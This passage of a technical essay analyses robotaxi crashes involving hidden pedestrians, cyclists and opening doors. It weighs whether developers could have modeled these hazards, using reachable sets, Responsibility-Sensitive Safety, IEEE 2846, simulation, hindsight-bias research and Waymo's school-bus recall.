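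The delay is much greater if the car slows beside every row of parked cars. If an average robotaxi ride includes 3 kilometers of such streets, driving them at 15 mph instead of 25 adds about three minutes. Across half a million rides a week, roughly Waymo's volume, passengers would lose about 25,000 hours, and people driving behind the robotaxis would lose time too. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Waymo, also warns that overcautious driving can surprise other road users and so create new dangers.

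Even at 10 mph, a car can't stop for a child who appears 2 meters ahead, though it would slow to about 7 mph before hitting the child. Only a speed of zero rules out every such collision, so a developer has to decide where hidden people are likely enough to justify slowing.

### A cyclist behind a truck

On February 6, 2024, a Waymo robotaxi was waiting at a four-way stop at 17th and Mississippi Streets in San Francisco while a large truck came through the intersection toward it. The robotaxi moved forward when its turn came. A cyclist had been following close behind the truck, hidden from the robotaxi, according to a Waymo statement quoted in *Driverless Waymo AV collides with bicyclist in SF accident* (Wessling, 2024). Gizmodo's version of the statement adds that the cyclist turned left across the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked heavily once the cyclist was fully visible but still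 hit the cyclist, who reported minor scratches.

The company's crash report to NHTSA, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), lists the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph. A car needs a little over 3 meters to stop from that speed, so driving more slowly would have helped only slightly. Waiting would have helped more, because a moving truck soon gets out of the way, whereas parked cars can block the view for a whole street. An 8-meter truck traveling at 10 mph takes less than two seconds to pass a given point, after which the robotaxi could have seen whether anyone was behind it.

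A human driver at the same stop sign might have made the same mistake, especially if the cyclist went out of turn. But cyclists often follow a larger vehicle through an intersection, and a robotaxi can wait to check for one without getting impatient.

### An opening door

On January 17, 2026, a Zoox robotaxi hit the driver's door of a parked 1977 Cadillac near 15th and Mission Streets in San Francisco. Zoox told Mission Local (2026) that the Cadillac's driver "suddenly opened their door" into the robotaxi's path. The company added that its car noticed the door and reacted, but could not have missed it. The collision smashed the driver's hand, according to his manager.

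The accounts conflict on whether the man was opening or closing the door. SFist (2026) relays the manager's statement to the San Francisco Chronicle that the man was closing the door when the robotaxi hit it. Mission Local, also citing the manager, wrote that he was trying to open it. If he was closing it, the door was already open and presumably visible, and the robotaxi failed at detection or planning. If he had just opened it, the behavior model may have given too little weight to the possibility of someone getting out of a parked car.

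Koopman suggests that a careful driver might slow down or move left in the lane if someone has just parked or is visibly sitting in a parked car. He adds that the public may never learn what happened, because Zoox has not released video.

Moving over usually delays a car less than slowing down. Suppose a robotaxi 2 meters wide is driving in the middle of a 3.5-meter lane, with parked cars 0.3 meters outside the lane. It passes them with about 1 meter to spare, roughly the width of an open door. If it moves half a meter to the left, it has about 1.5 meters and loses no time. Where oncoming traffic is close or the lane is narrow, the car would have to slow down instead.

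### Whether the companies could have modeled hidden people

In Santa Monica, the autonomous vehicle needed to allow for a child running out near a school at drop-off time. This applies whether the other vehicles were double-parked or queued, since either can hide a child.

The danger was known, and the robotaxi had just dropped off its own passenger at the school. Waymo also had experience with people and vehicles emerging from behind obstructions. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) list Waymo's collision with the San Francisco cyclist and two others, from October 2023 and April 2024, in which a bus and an SUV hid other cars. They note that the human drivers involved did not avoid these collisions either.

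Researchers had already modeled this behavior more than two years before the Santa Monica crash. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* simulated a human driver going 10 m/s (22 mph) toward a large stopped vehicle, which the paper's illustration labels as double-parked. When the modeled driver believed there was a 20 percent chance of a hidden pedestrian, it slowed until it could see behind the vehicle and then sped up again. When it put the chance at zero, it drove past at full speed. The researchers compared this false certainty to that of novice and drunk drivers. In another version, where the modeled driver could move sideways within its lane, it shifted left and got a clear view about a second sooner.

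The simulation is a simplified model of human driving and doesn't show what Waymo's robotaxis could do. In it, the pedestrian could be in only one place and, if present, always stepped out. The real chance that a child will run out from behind a given vehicle is also far below 20 percent, even near a school. But an engineer could have written a simpler rule that lowered the car's maximum speed near schools at drop-off time.

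The danger also passes the usable test, because the rule would delay passengers by only seconds. So Waymo could have modeled it. Whether the company's software had this gap is less certain. The software may have given some weight to hidden children and chosen 17 mph as a compromise, in which case it got the amount of caution slightly wrong. NHTSA's inquiry could establish this if the agency publishes how the car chose its speed.

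The cyclist's case is simpler. In ordinary traffic, someone may be following close behind a large vehicle, and a rule to wait until the truck has passed would be easy to write. A robotaxi that waited an extra two seconds for each of ten trucks a day would lose 20 seconds. This gap passes all three tests, though a car that waits too long at a busy four-way stop may lose its turn.

The Zoox crash is harder to judge while the facts are in dispute. Drivers and cyclists have always had to watch for opening doors, and a planner can account for the danger by keeping extra space beside parked cars. This adds almost no delay when there is room to move over. Without that room, slowing beside every parked car would cause as much delay as slowing for children who might be hidden, unless the software can tell which cars have people in them.

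### Recent research on hidden road users

*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) divides research on hidden road users into two main groups. Analytical methods calculate every place a hidden road user could reach. Learned methods estimate where hidden people or vehicles probably are, in some cases from the behavior of visible road users. For example, a car that stops mid-block for no apparent reason may have stopped for a pedestrian the robotaxi can't see.

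Nyberg and colleagues propose a mainly analytical planner. They simulated a car traveling at about 15 m/s (34 mph) toward the crest of a hill, where its view ahead shrank from 50 meters to 15. A planner that did not account for the hidden road could not stop the car in time for a stationary vehicle just beyond the crest. With a safety check added, the car stopped in time, but it also braked hard when the road was empty, then accelerated rapidly until the check stopped it again. The proposed planner slowed the car smoothly before the crest, so the safety check did not have to intervene.

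By the safe-speed formula, with the study's braking limit of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car that can see only 15 meters ahead has to slow to about 11 m/s (25 mph). A car that plans for this can slow gradually, which removes much of the discomfort and some of the risk of a rear-end crash, but it still loses time.

The result does not directly apply to Santa Monica. The simulation had a single lane and perfect detection of everything in view. The planner's guarantee also covers only hidden road users who follow traffic rules, and a child who runs into the road between intersections may be breaking them. Without that assumption, the planner would have to allow for a child behind every parked car, and the robotaxi would drive very slowly.

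A car can limit this caution by working out which hidden road users matter. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) ranks them by how much the car's plan would change if it knew they were there, and uses models that process both images and language to identify the important ones. Such a model might infer from a school, a crossing guard and a line of stopped cars that a child could run out, a risk that a speed rule based only on posted limits would miss.

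*BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of keeping track of people and vehicles that the sensors detected before something blocked the view. The software keeps a hypothesis about where each one is, much as Cummings wanted Waymo's cars to keep track of a cat that had gone under them. In one example, an existing system stopped tracking a hidden road user and planned a path that crossed that road user's future path, while the new system left more room. This could help a car avoid a cyclist who rides into view and then disappears behind a truck, but it would not help with the girl in Santa Monica if the car never detected her before she ran out.

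## Planning for a range of behavior instead of the likeliest one

The three tests each start from a particular behavior, such as a pedestrian who keeps walking or a bus that does not yield. Engineers can never be sure they have listed all such behaviors. Under one proposal, the developer instead states limits on how fast other road users can move, turn and brake, and the car stays safe against anything they could do within those limits.

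### Every position a road user can reach

The simplest limit is a top speed. A person who moves no faster than $u$ will be inside a circle of radius $ut$ after $t$ seconds. Engineers call the positions inside the circle the person's reachable set. In its 2022 slides on the standard IEEE 2846, IEEE listed a laboratory study in which the fastest walkers reached 1.8 m/s. At that limit, the circle has a radius of 5.4 meters after three seconds. If the car stays out of the circle as it grows, it can't hit her, even if she turns around.

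Vehicles can't change speed or direction as freely, so their reachable sets have more complicated shapes. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) computes them in small time steps. The software starts from a vehicle's measured position and speed, then works out every state that an allowed acceleration could produce one step later. It discards states above a maximum speed and repeats the calculation from the remaining ones. At each step it also adds the outline of the vehicle's body to the possible positions.

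The sets soon become too large to plan around. After eight seconds, about as far ahead as Zoox predicts, the walker's circle is 29 meters across, wider than most city streets. Planners therefore apply the limits only for the time the car needs to stop. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes guarantees that a car will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds. Some versions also leave out behavior that would make the other road user solely responsible for a crash.

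### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed the best-known set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They argued that test driving could not prove a car safe enough. Showing that it causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles, and every change to the planning software would restart the count.

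RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause a crash, and that it will make up for other drivers' mistakes when it can do so without causing another crash. The car can still be in a crash, because when it has traffic on all sides, it can't stop another car from swerving into it.

The simplest rule sets a following distance. Suppose that a car at speed $v_r$ follows another at speed $v_f$. The minimum safe distance between them is

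$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time $\rho$ if it accelerates at $a$ throughout. The third is its stopping distance from the resulting speed, at the weakest braking it commits to, $b_{\min}$. The last is the stopping distance of the car ahead at the hardest braking anyone expects of it, $b_{\max}$.

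If both cars are going 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the response time is half a second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 5 and $b_{\max}$ is 8, the distance is

$$6.7 + 0.25 + 20.7 - 11.2 \approx 16.5 \text{ m}$$

or about 1.2 seconds of driving. If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car has to start braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, provided that the car ahead stays within its limit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later verified the rule for motion along a lane with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof.

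If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the safe distance is 18.7 meters, and a car following at 16.5 meters could hit it at about 11 mph. Removing the braking limit would mean treating every car ahead as if it were already standing still, which would make the safe distance 27.7 meters. The RSS paper rejects this because traffic could not flow normally, and argues that regulators should choose the limit.

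### The assumptions in IEEE 2846

IEEE 2846 turns this idea into a list of limits that developers have to consider. For a car following another road user, the limit is how hard that road user may brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the limits include top speed, turning rate and response time. The standard lets developers set the numbers. In its slides, IEEE identified only two such assumptions in existing regulations, one of them the assumption in a German rule that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s².

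Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to measure the limits of how road users move in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Their software treated each car in turn as the automated one and recorded the most extreme movement of everyone around it.

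The results depend heavily on the situation. Pedestrians crossing without a crosswalk reached 8.24 m/s (18 mph), while pedestrians alongside a car moved sideways at no more than 0.22 m/s. The second figure is low because the researchers counted only people whose paths would never meet the car's, and put anyone who stepped off the curb in a different category. A developer who used 0.22 m/s as the limit for people on the sidewalk would be assuming that none of them will step into the road.

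A few hours of calm traffic can also give a braking limit that is far too low. The hardest braking by any vehicle ahead of another was about 2 m/s². In the example above, that limit would let a car follow little more than a meter behind another at 30 mph.

### The crashes under stated limits

In Tempe, a forecast of everywhere Elaine Herzberg could walk, up to a set speed limit, would have included the car's path from the first detection. The NTSB reported that she was then about halfway across the left-turn lanes, which was 7.2 meters from the car's lane, based on the road widths in its accident report. At a limit of 1.8 m/s, she could have reached the lane in 4 seconds, and the car was 5.6 seconds away. This forecast needs only her position, so it would still have worked after the software lost her tracking history. But the software would have had to apply the walking limit to an object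 that it labeled a vehicle, a bicycle or "other."

In Mountain View, Google's car needed only to allow for the bus holding its speed, and it would have waited.

The same assumption would have kept Cruise's car from turning in front of the Prius on Geary Boulevard, if the sensors could detect the Prius in time. The assumption would have had to start from the Prius's measured speed, because a planner that assumed drivers obey the 25 mph speed limit would have calculated that the Prius was 4.8 seconds away when it was only 3 seconds away.

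In Las Vegas, the other car could have kept going or stopped. Its reachable set would have covered both the robotaxi's lane and the shoulder lane the robotaxi steered toward, so the planner's safest choice would have been to brake in its own lane. Zoox did not publish the distances, so it is unclear whether the robotaxi could have stopped.

A following-distance rule would have covered the articulated bus, since any vehicle ahead may brake. But the car has to measure that distance to the actual rear of the bus, and a model that treats the bus as rigid can misplace the rear by more than 2 meters. RSS allows for this by using the worst case over every point of a vehicle, including semi-trailers. The towed pickup was harder to cover. If the software computed the pickup's reachable set from the equations for an ordinary trailer, the set would contain only paths on which the pickup straightened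 out and would omit the path it actually took.

In the Cruise pedestrian crash, assuming that pedestrians move no faster than walking speed would have helped by luck. The woman stopped about a meter outside the robotaxi's lane and could have stepped back into it, so the car would have had to slow down. Once the Nissan hit her, the walking-speed limit no longer described her motion. If the Nissan kept its speed, it carried her about 16 meters in 1.7 seconds, while a walker covers 3 meters in that time. Raising the limit to the Nissan's speed would include that motion, but the robotaxi would then have to allow for any pedestrian within 28 meters landing in its path over the next 2.9 seconds.

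A developer could raise the limit only for a person in front of a vehicle that can no longer stop. That would work, but someone would have to anticipate the collision first, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. RSS has the same gap by design. It compares the automated car with each other road user separately, which keeps the calculation fast and the proof simple but leaves out what two other road users might do to each other.

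Limits on how far a person can move would have worked better once the robotaxi had stopped. A person who was at the front bumper two seconds ago is within 3.6 meters of it if she can only walk, and that area includes the space under the car. The software would only have had to keep treating that area as possibly occupied after losing track of her.

### What the limits cost

Suppose that a pedestrian stands 2 meters from the path of a car and may run toward it at top speed $u$ at any moment. She needs $t_p = 2/u$ seconds to get there. A car traveling at speed $v$ that is closer than $vt_p$ will pass before she arrives. From any farther away, it must be able to stop. With a response time $t$ and braking $a$, this requires

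$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le vt_p, \quad \text{so} \quad v \le 2a(t_p - t)$$

The table uses a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 m/s². The first three speeds come from studies that IEEE listed, and the last is the maximum that Certad and colleagues measured.

| Pedestrian's top speed (m/s) | Observed in | Car's highest safe speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Walking | 25 |
| 4.0 | Jogging | 6 |
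| 4.6 | Crossing illegally at an intersection | 4 |
| 8.24 | Crossing without a crosswalk in Aachen | The car can't pass |

The calculation is strict because it assumes the pedestrian reaches top speed instantly, which nobody can do. If the pedestrian instead speeds up at no more than 2 m/s², the value in an RSS example, the car can pass at 35 mph. But at 6.45 m/s², the highest acceleration in the Aachen data, the car can pass at only 15 mph. Some of that maximum may be measurement error, since the RSS paper gives Usain Bolt's acceleration as about 3 m/s².

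RSS avoids most of this slowing with rules about who has priority. On a road where cars have priority, the car may drive as if people on the sidewalk will stay there. If someone enters the road while the car can still stop, it must stop, even though it has priority.

Merging is also difficult. With the numbers in the following-distance example, a car joining traffic at 30 mph needs 16.5 meters in front and 16.5 behind. Including its own length of about 4.5 meters, it needs a gap of 37.5 meters. Cars that follow each other two seconds apart leave about 27 meters. The robotaxi might have to wait at the end of the ramp until traffic thinned out or somebody made room for it.

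Robotics researchers encountered this problem in crowds before it became important on roads. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called it the "freezing robot" problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Even perfect forecasts of each person's path may not help, because a dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for the robot. People get through such crowds because others move aside for them.

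Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this cooperation, and they developed a prediction method to do so. Streets are usually more orderly than crowds, but a merging car also depends on cooperation, and the assumption that others would cooperate failed in Mountain View.

Excessive caution may also have contributed to the 25 rear-end crashes that Uber's test cars suffered before Tempe. But the NTSB did not report how many followed unnecessary braking, and cars driven by people get rear-ended too.

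Engineers can make the car less cautious by shrinking the reachable sets, but this brings back some of the forecasting that the sets were meant to replace. The forced-merging study considers only an estimated range of accelerations for each nearby vehicle, instead of every acceleration it is capable of. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) sorts recorded pedestrians by what they were doing and builds the set from those who behaved like the person in view. Its safety guarantee then depends on recognizing the behavior correctly. If software using this method had misjudged Herzberg as waiting for traffic to pass, the smaller set might have left out her crossing.

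### Whether the gap has only moved into the limits

Explicit limits are useful mainly because people can examine them before anyone gets hurt. Uber's software also contained limits, but nobody had written them down as limits. It treated any unidentified object as having a top speed of zero, even in the middle of a road. If Uber had been required to document that for a regulator, somebody would probably have objected.

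Outsiders can also check the arithmetic. For example, the RSS paper gives a safe distance of roughly 15 meters from a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, but the response time, acceleration and braking it specifies seem to yield only about 5 meters. A reader can find this kind of discrepancy in an afternoon, whereas finding the equivalent error in a trained network could take months, and an outsider would rarely have access to the network.

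Whoever sets the limits on what other people can do may still set them wrong. RSS lets a car pull in front of another vehicle if that vehicle has room to slow down. In the Mountain View crash, whether the rule would have let Google's car pull out may have depended on how hard the developer assumed the bus would brake. If the bus driver took a second to respond and then braked at 3 m/s², the bus needed about 14 meters, more than the 10 to 13 it had, so the rule would have kept the car at the curb. If the developer had assumed braking at 5 m/s², the bus would have needed about 11 meters, and the rule might have allowed the move.

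Limits also apply to particular situations, which someone has to list. IEEE's initial list did not include a crossing like Herzberg's. IEEE's working group also excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A correct walking limit does not protect a pedestrian whom the software labels a vehicle and predicts will stay in a lane.

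Another problem with RSS is that a car can avoid blame without avoiding harm. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car is not at fault under RSS, and the paper concludes that it can approach at normal speed without allowing for that possibility. A careful driver who saw her looking at her phone would slow down.

The objection is correct that limits still require judgment, but it understates what they achieve. A few numbers would have covered the pedestrian in Tempe, the bus in Mountain View and the Prius in San Francisco without anyone having to foresee those crashes. Limits work well when a road user does something ordinary that the software had rated unlikely, but they fail when the kind of motion changes, as when a person who was walking is thrown. Inspecting the limits might not have helped in that case either, since most reviewers would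 have considered 1.8 m/s, or even 4.6 m/s, reasonable for a pedestrian.

### Generating rare events

Developers can also prepare for behavior that a fleet has never recorded by simulating it. Older simulators rebuild scenes from recorded drives. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) argues that this ties them to the original data and that they handle new or fast-changing scenes poorly as a result. OmniDreams instead generates what the car's sensors would pick up as the car moves, including views that no real car recorded. In an example from NVIDIA, the simulated car turns right at an intersection where the recorded car drove straight.

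Waymo (2026) has a similar system, the Waymo World Model, which generates lidar data as well as camera images. Its published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a reckless driver leaving the road. Engineers can change the road layout and the behavior of other vehicles, or describe a scene in words.

This shows that the software can produce convincing rare scenes, but not that cars trained or tested on them crash less often. Martechvibe, a trade site, noted that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark comparisons or independent validation.

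Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explained in 2017 why simulators are hard to validate. A simulator that perfectly reproduces the crash rate of one version of the driving software may not accurately predict the crash rate of the next. The new version may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not reproduce their confusion because the old version never caused it.

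Their argument counts against using a simulator to prove that a car is safe, but much less against using one to find faults. The fault behind a plausible simulated crash is worth fixing even if nobody knows how often the crash would occur. OpenDriveLab's World Engine takes this approach. It looks for situations in which a driving model fails, rebuilds them as editable scenes, generates harder variations and trains the model on those.

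Whether such a system would have prepared Cruise's car for October 2023 depends on which recorded scenes it started from. Cruise's logs almost certainly contained no pedestrian thrown from one lane into another, but they probably did contain cars passing close to people standing in the road. A generator that varied the speeds and positions could have turned some of those scenes into collisions. To be useful, it would also have had to simulate what happens to a person's body after the collision. A generator trained only on ordinary traffic may never produce that unless an engineer specifies it.

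## Whether hindsight and the choice of cause undermine these verdicts

Nearly every gap examined so far has passed all three tests. Such a uniform result is suspicious because it may come from the way people look back at crashes. A skeptic could argue that traffic is too varied for any developer to cover, that knowing the outcome makes every crash look predictable, or that blaming the behavior model misdescribes how crashes happen.

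### The endless variety of traffic

The argument from variety has four steps:

1. Traffic produces an endless number of distinct sequences of events.
2. A behavior model can cover only some of them.
3. Sooner or later, a car will therefore meet a sequence that its model does not cover.
4. So nobody can expect a developer to have covered the sequence that led to this crash.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow. Even if some gap will always remain, someone might have been able to close this one.

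Suppose that 1,000 behaviors matter and that engineers have a 99 percent chance of modeling each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance that they get all of them right is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000, so they will almost certainly leave a gap somewhere. But they still have a 99 percent chance of avoiding any particular gap, so the near certainty of leaving one somewhere doesn't excuse leaving an obvious one.

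A better version of the argument is that engineers have limited time. They have to decide which behaviors to work on first, and a crash draws attention to one they ranked too low. This has some force for Cruise, whose cars had probably never encountered a collision like the one in the next lane, but little for Uber, which already trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. Limited time is also a poor excuse when the fix is a single rule, such as staying put after an impact if the software has lost track of a pedestrian.

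Crashes also look less varied when they are described more broadly. Bauranov argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* that the industry's problem is less that accidents happen than that "the same ones keep happening." Eight months after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning, started to pull over with the barrier caught on it, and scraped five parked vehicles. Bauranov adds that NHTSA's incident database contains more cases of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

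Bauranov groups events by what the car did, so two crashes in the same group may have different causes in the software. The Waymo car hit a barrier rather than a person, and it may have kept going for a reason unrelated to losing track of an object. Still, "the car has just hit something and is about to move" is one situation, and a developer can write a rule for it without listing everything a car might hit.

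The first three steps do support a different conclusion, which is that if gaps are inevitable, a developer should have a backup for when one appears, such as an independent braking system or an attentive operator. A company that believed gaps in its own software were inevitable had good reason to keep Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### Judging a crash after learning the outcome

Everyone who has judged these crashes knew how they ended. If that knowledge makes an outcome seem more likely than it did beforehand, and people can't correct for this effect, then verdicts that a danger was known or a precaution was obvious may be too harsh.

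The classic evidence is in Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper. In the first of its three experiments, Fischhoff randomly assigned students in Israel to five groups. All of them read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a British war against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence reporting a different one of four possible outcomes as true, so three of those groups received a false report. The students then gave a probability for each outcome. Fischhoff ran this design six times with 80 to 100 students each time, using four events in total.

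In one of the runs, students who had read only the passage gave the British an average 34 percent chance of victory, while those who had also read that the British won gave them 57 percent. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had happened rated it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an outcome roughly doubled its apparent odds, and the increase was proportionally larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

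The students also rated how much each detail in the passage mattered, on a seven-point scale. One detail was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated it 5.8, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had. In the third, 94 students guessed how uninformed students at other universities had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8-point difference. The third task is the most similar to asking what Uber's engineers should have expected.

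FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues reproduced the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people, but Seda and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect in 2025. Still, other research over fifty years has found hindsight bias in many settings, and warning people about it does little to reduce it, so it would be rash to assume that the verdicts on these crashes are free of it.

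A distortion of this size would not change the verdict on Tempe. That estimate was based on an assumed rate of one person crossing in front of an Uber test car every 10,000 miles. If hindsight made the assumed rate twice the true one, the logs from the test route would still contain about 28 examples instead of 56. The figures for the Cruise crash are less reliable, because they are based on a guess that one in 100 pedestrians hit by a car lands in front of another moving vehicle. If that guess is ten times too high, such collisions still happen about 75 times a year in the United States.

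Changing one's mind after a crash can be reasonable rather than biased. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four wars like the one being judged, two of them won by the Gurkhas. On learning that the Gurkhas won this one too, the judge may properly raise the estimate of their chances above 50 percent. A crash is likewise evidence of how often that kind of crash happens, so a regulator can reasonably demand more afterward. But that evidence can't count against engineers who finished their work before the crash.

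### Which evidence is older than the crash

Evidence with an earlier date is the best protection against hindsight. The table sorts the main evidence for five of the verdicts.

| Gap | From before the crash | From afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, Tempe | Operators' training on jaywalkers, national figures on pedestrian deaths, tracking research from 2004 and 2008, Volvo's braking system | Interviews with operators, simulations by Uber and Volvo, the city's count of pedestrians |
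| Towed pickup, Phoenix | The old technique of extending an object's observed motion | The broad description of the gap |
| Pedestrian thrown into the next lane, San Francisco | Joint prediction methods from 2021, general accident statistics | The guess about how often this happens, the similar crashes of 2026 |
| Person under the car, San Francisco | Cruise's own rule that an unidentified object might be a person | Cruise's estimate of how often the defect would matter |
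| Hidden child, Santa Monica | The school zone, a 2023 simulation of a pedestrian behind a stopped vehicle, Waymo's earlier collisions with hidden road users | The estimate of how much slower the car needed to be |

Hindsight is least likely to have distorted the case against Uber. Elaine Herzberg's death could have influenced the operators' memories of meeting jaywalkers, but it could not have influenced the training. The NTSB also described the safety risk from the software's limitations as "anticipated," and Uber had not managed that risk adequately.

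A stopping-distance calculation gives the same result whether it is done before or after a crash, but hindsight affects which calculations people think to do.

The case of the thrown pedestrian is the most open to the charge of hindsight. Accident statistics do not cover robotaxis, so somebody at Cruise would have had to connect them to the car's planning, and that connection is much easier to make now. The woman's presence in the Nissan's lane looks crucial because the Nissan hit her. If its driver had stopped, nobody would remember that she was there. Similarly, Fischhoff's students gave less weight to the officers' caution when they thought the British had lost.

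The usable test partly corrects for hindsight because it also counts the occasions when the other driver stops. Even with those included, slowing down near a pedestrian stranded in traffic still has little downside. The test does not correct for the fact that the precaution was chosen after the crash.

Besides hindsight, self-interest can bias judgments about a crash, because people who may have to pay for it have reason to find it unpredictable. Cruise's executives also knew the outcome, yet they dismissed the question of whether the car could have anticipated it as an insane hypothetical.

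A developer could check for hindsight by copying Fischhoff's design. It would show engineers from another company recordings that stop three seconds before the critical moment, mixed with many uneventful ones, and ask them when the car should slow down. If the engineers chose the recording of the Nissan and the pedestrian no more often than the uneventful ones, the verdict against Cruise would look much weaker.

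### The operator, the company and the state

The NTSB did not include the software's forecast in its official explanation of the Tempe crash. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The agency said Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively, and having no adequate way of dealing with their tendency to stop paying attention, and it attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

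This suggests a deeper objection, that tracing the crash to a gap in the behavior model is misleading even if every statement about the model is true. A crash like this one happens only when several things go wrong in different parts of a system. Naming one of them as the cause makes the others look less important, and a company that repairs only that one leaves the others, which could combine in some other way to cause another crash.

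Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the best-known theory of this kind and set it out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats accidents as failures of control rather than chains of broken parts. Each level of a system, from the software up to the regulator, has to keep the level below it within safe limits. To do that, it needs a way to act, feedback on what is happening, and an accurate model of what it controls.

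In Tempe, control failed at every level. The software's model did not account for the pedestrian's crossing. The operator was supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but it gave her no feedback when it detected an emergency and began its one-second pause. Uber's managers were supposed to make sure operators watched the road. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a machine that usually works. The managers, like the software, therefore failed to account for predictable behavior. Arizona did too little to supervise the company.

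Leveson's theory is compatible with the idea of a gap, since an inaccurate model is one of the control failures it describes. Under this theory, though, the car's model was one of several inaccurate models, and correcting it would have left the others unchanged.

A commentary printed with the reprint of Fischhoff's paper goes further, suggesting that the idea of a cause may itself be a product of hindsight, because people who know the outcome see a chain leading to it. It proposes asking instead which constraints shape the opportunities and risks of a job, and how to make them clear to the people doing it. But it acknowledges that hindsight can distort this approach too, because an investigator who knows the outcome will overestimate how noticeable the relevant information was.

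### What "traced to a gap" can still mean

Tracing a crash to a gap can mean only that, with everything else unchanged, the crash would probably not have happened without the gap. In Tempe, a forecast that Herzberg would keep walking would have let the car brake gently about four seconds before impact, even if the operator had kept watching her phone.

The NTSB also found that if the operator had been attentive, she would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Volvo's braking system would probably also have prevented the crash or made it less severe if Uber had left it on. These statements can all be true, since there is no fixed amount of causation to divide among the software, the operator and the company.

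Tracing a crash to a gap in the software's model does not show that the gap was the most important cause. The NTSB had a good reason to list the test car's operator first among the causes. She was the safeguard against everything the software might get wrong, so an attentive operator would have covered gaps that nobody had found yet. But the order does not rank blame, because the NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

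The order also doesn't apply to robotaxis, which have nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff are a weaker safeguard because they may connect too late, as Cruise's did. With no operator in the car to catch mistakes, more depends on the behavior model and on what the company has arranged for when the model fails.

A crash may not be traceable to a gap even in the modest sense. Nobody can yet trace the Santa Monica crash to one with much confidence, because Waymo's software may have allowed for hidden children and still chosen a speed slightly too high.

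### Whether Waymo's school-bus repair worked

If engineers could have closed these gaps beforehand, they should at least be able to close them afterward. Waymo's traffic violations around school buses test this. They were not crashes, but they involve the behavior model.

Drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped, or began to stop, but then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed this to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and move the car out of the way.

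Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and installed a fix between November 5 and 17. The company filed the recall on December 10, covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 citations and no collisions. It left the space for the cause blank, as it did in its filing on the towed pickup.

Stopping for a school bus is an elementary rule, so the endless variety of road situations doesn't explain this defect. Waymo wrote that the defect appeared only with the August release, and Cruise's problem with articulated buses also came from an update. A developer can guard against such defects by running each new version through situations that the old one handled. But Waymo's account may be incomplete. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, it considered earlier incidents of this kind very likely because the cars had driven more than 100 million miles.

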